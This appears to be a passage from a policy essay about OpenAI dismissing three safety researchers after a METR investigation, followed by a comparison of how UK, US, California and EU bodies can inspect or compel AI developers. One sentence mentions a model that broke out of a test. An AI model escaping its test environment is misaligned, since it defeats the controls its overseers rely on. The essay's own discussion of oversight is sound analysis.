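On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and had co-written the 2020 report that proposed verifiable claims for AI developers.

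OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons in public, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

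The researchers gave much more detail. Korbak said that OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni add in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

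Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she had access to for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and says she told the executive within minutes.

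The three also denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information, a news site. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

OpenAI's best argument is that safety staff have to follow the same confidentiality rules as everyone else, and perhaps stricter ones, because details of how a model broke out of a test could help an attacker. Employers often have good reasons not to discuss dismissals in public, and OpenAI may have evidence that isn't in the letter. If its account is right, enforcing the rules could help outside review, because a company will share more with evaluators if it trusts its staff to stay within agreed channels.

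If Korbak's account is right, outside evaluators have a serious problem, because they often rely on an insider to tell them what a dataset leaves out. The three investigators behind METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and the company invited them back twice to make up for limits in the data. An employee who fears dismissal for saying too much may answer only the question asked. Evaluators would then learn less, even if OpenAI kept its promise to give them access like an employee's.

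The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Both could be partly true, for example if Korbak broke a rule that nobody had explained clearly. The most useful evidence would be his messages to METR, the policy in force when he sent them and OpenAI's record of why it dismissed him. METR presumably has its own copies of the messages.

OpenAI's safety committee would be suitable to ask for the rest, and the researchers addressed their letter partly to it. The committee could have an outside lawyer examine the records and publish a conclusion without the confidential details. The letter also asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI should do this whichever account is right, because even a justified dismissal will frighten staff who can't tell what is allowed.

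SB 53 might not have helped Korbak, since METR isn't on its list of recipients and he describes the contact as his job rather than as whistleblowing. Lawmakers could extend the list to evaluators the company has engaged. Companies would worry about leaks, but these evaluators would normally have signed confidentiality agreements already.

### Testing by consent and powers to compel

Some government bodies depend on a developer's cooperation, while others can demand evidence or seek fines.

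| | What it can see | What it can compel | Who can weaken or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Models, safeguards and documents that developers agree to share | Nothing | British ministers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The same | Nothing | The Commerce Department |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | SB 53 requires companies to file these, but gives the office no power to inspect records | The governor and legislature |
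| California's Attorney General | Public documents, tips from employees, and records obtained in an investigation | Records, by subpoena; penalties, through a court | Voters, every four years; the legislature can change the law |
| European AI Office, as part of the European Commission | Signatories' full frameworks, model reports and incident reports, plus anything it demands | Information, access to models, safety measures, recalls and fines | EU lawmakers can change its powers; the EU's top court can cancel a fine |

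AISI and CAISI have found weaknesses in developers' safeguards, and it probably helped that the developers took part voluntarily. A company may be more willing to share its least restricted model with testers who can't fine it. But if a developer declines a test or offers too little time, the institutes have no legal power to make it cooperate.

Governments can also easily redirect the institutes. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security, while the US Commerce Department turned its safety institute into CAISI. A law could give both institutes the right to test the most capable models before release. This might make companies more guarded, but it would matter most for those that share the least.

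In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives evidence and the Attorney General can act on it. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, how officials triage information about incidents is one of the early decisions that will shape the law for years. If the Office doesn't pass on a worrying summary about Heron, the Attorney General may never know there is anything to investigate. The public can't yet tell how well this works, because the Office's first annual report on incidents isn't due until 2027.

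The Attorney General's investigation of OpenAI over the July hack is the clearest public use of state powers over a frontier developer so far. It could produce evidence that no desk reviewer can get. But the Attorney General's office has many other responsibilities, and it needs either technical experts or a very good tip to know which records to demand.

Since August 2026 the European AI Office has had the strongest powers of the five. If it doubts Heron's published score of 41%, it can ask for the test logs, and the Commission can fine the developer for sending false, incomplete or misleading ones, even if Heron turns out to be safe. If the logs aren't enough to check the score, the Commission can require access to the model and appoint independent experts to test it. It can then demand better safeguards or restrict the model's sale in Europe.

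A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a suspected risk. Kodama and Chen note that companies that don't sign the Code should expect more demands, because the office will know less about how they comply. Among the large American developers, this mainly affects Meta.

The office had held these powers for only four months by December, and its requests for information can stay confidential, so the public may not hear about the first ones. Its main weakness is that it can act against models on the European market but would have much less power over a model that a developer used only inside its American offices, possibly for months. An employee in California who reports a danger from such a model to the Attorney General has legal protection, and the Attorney General can subpoena the records.
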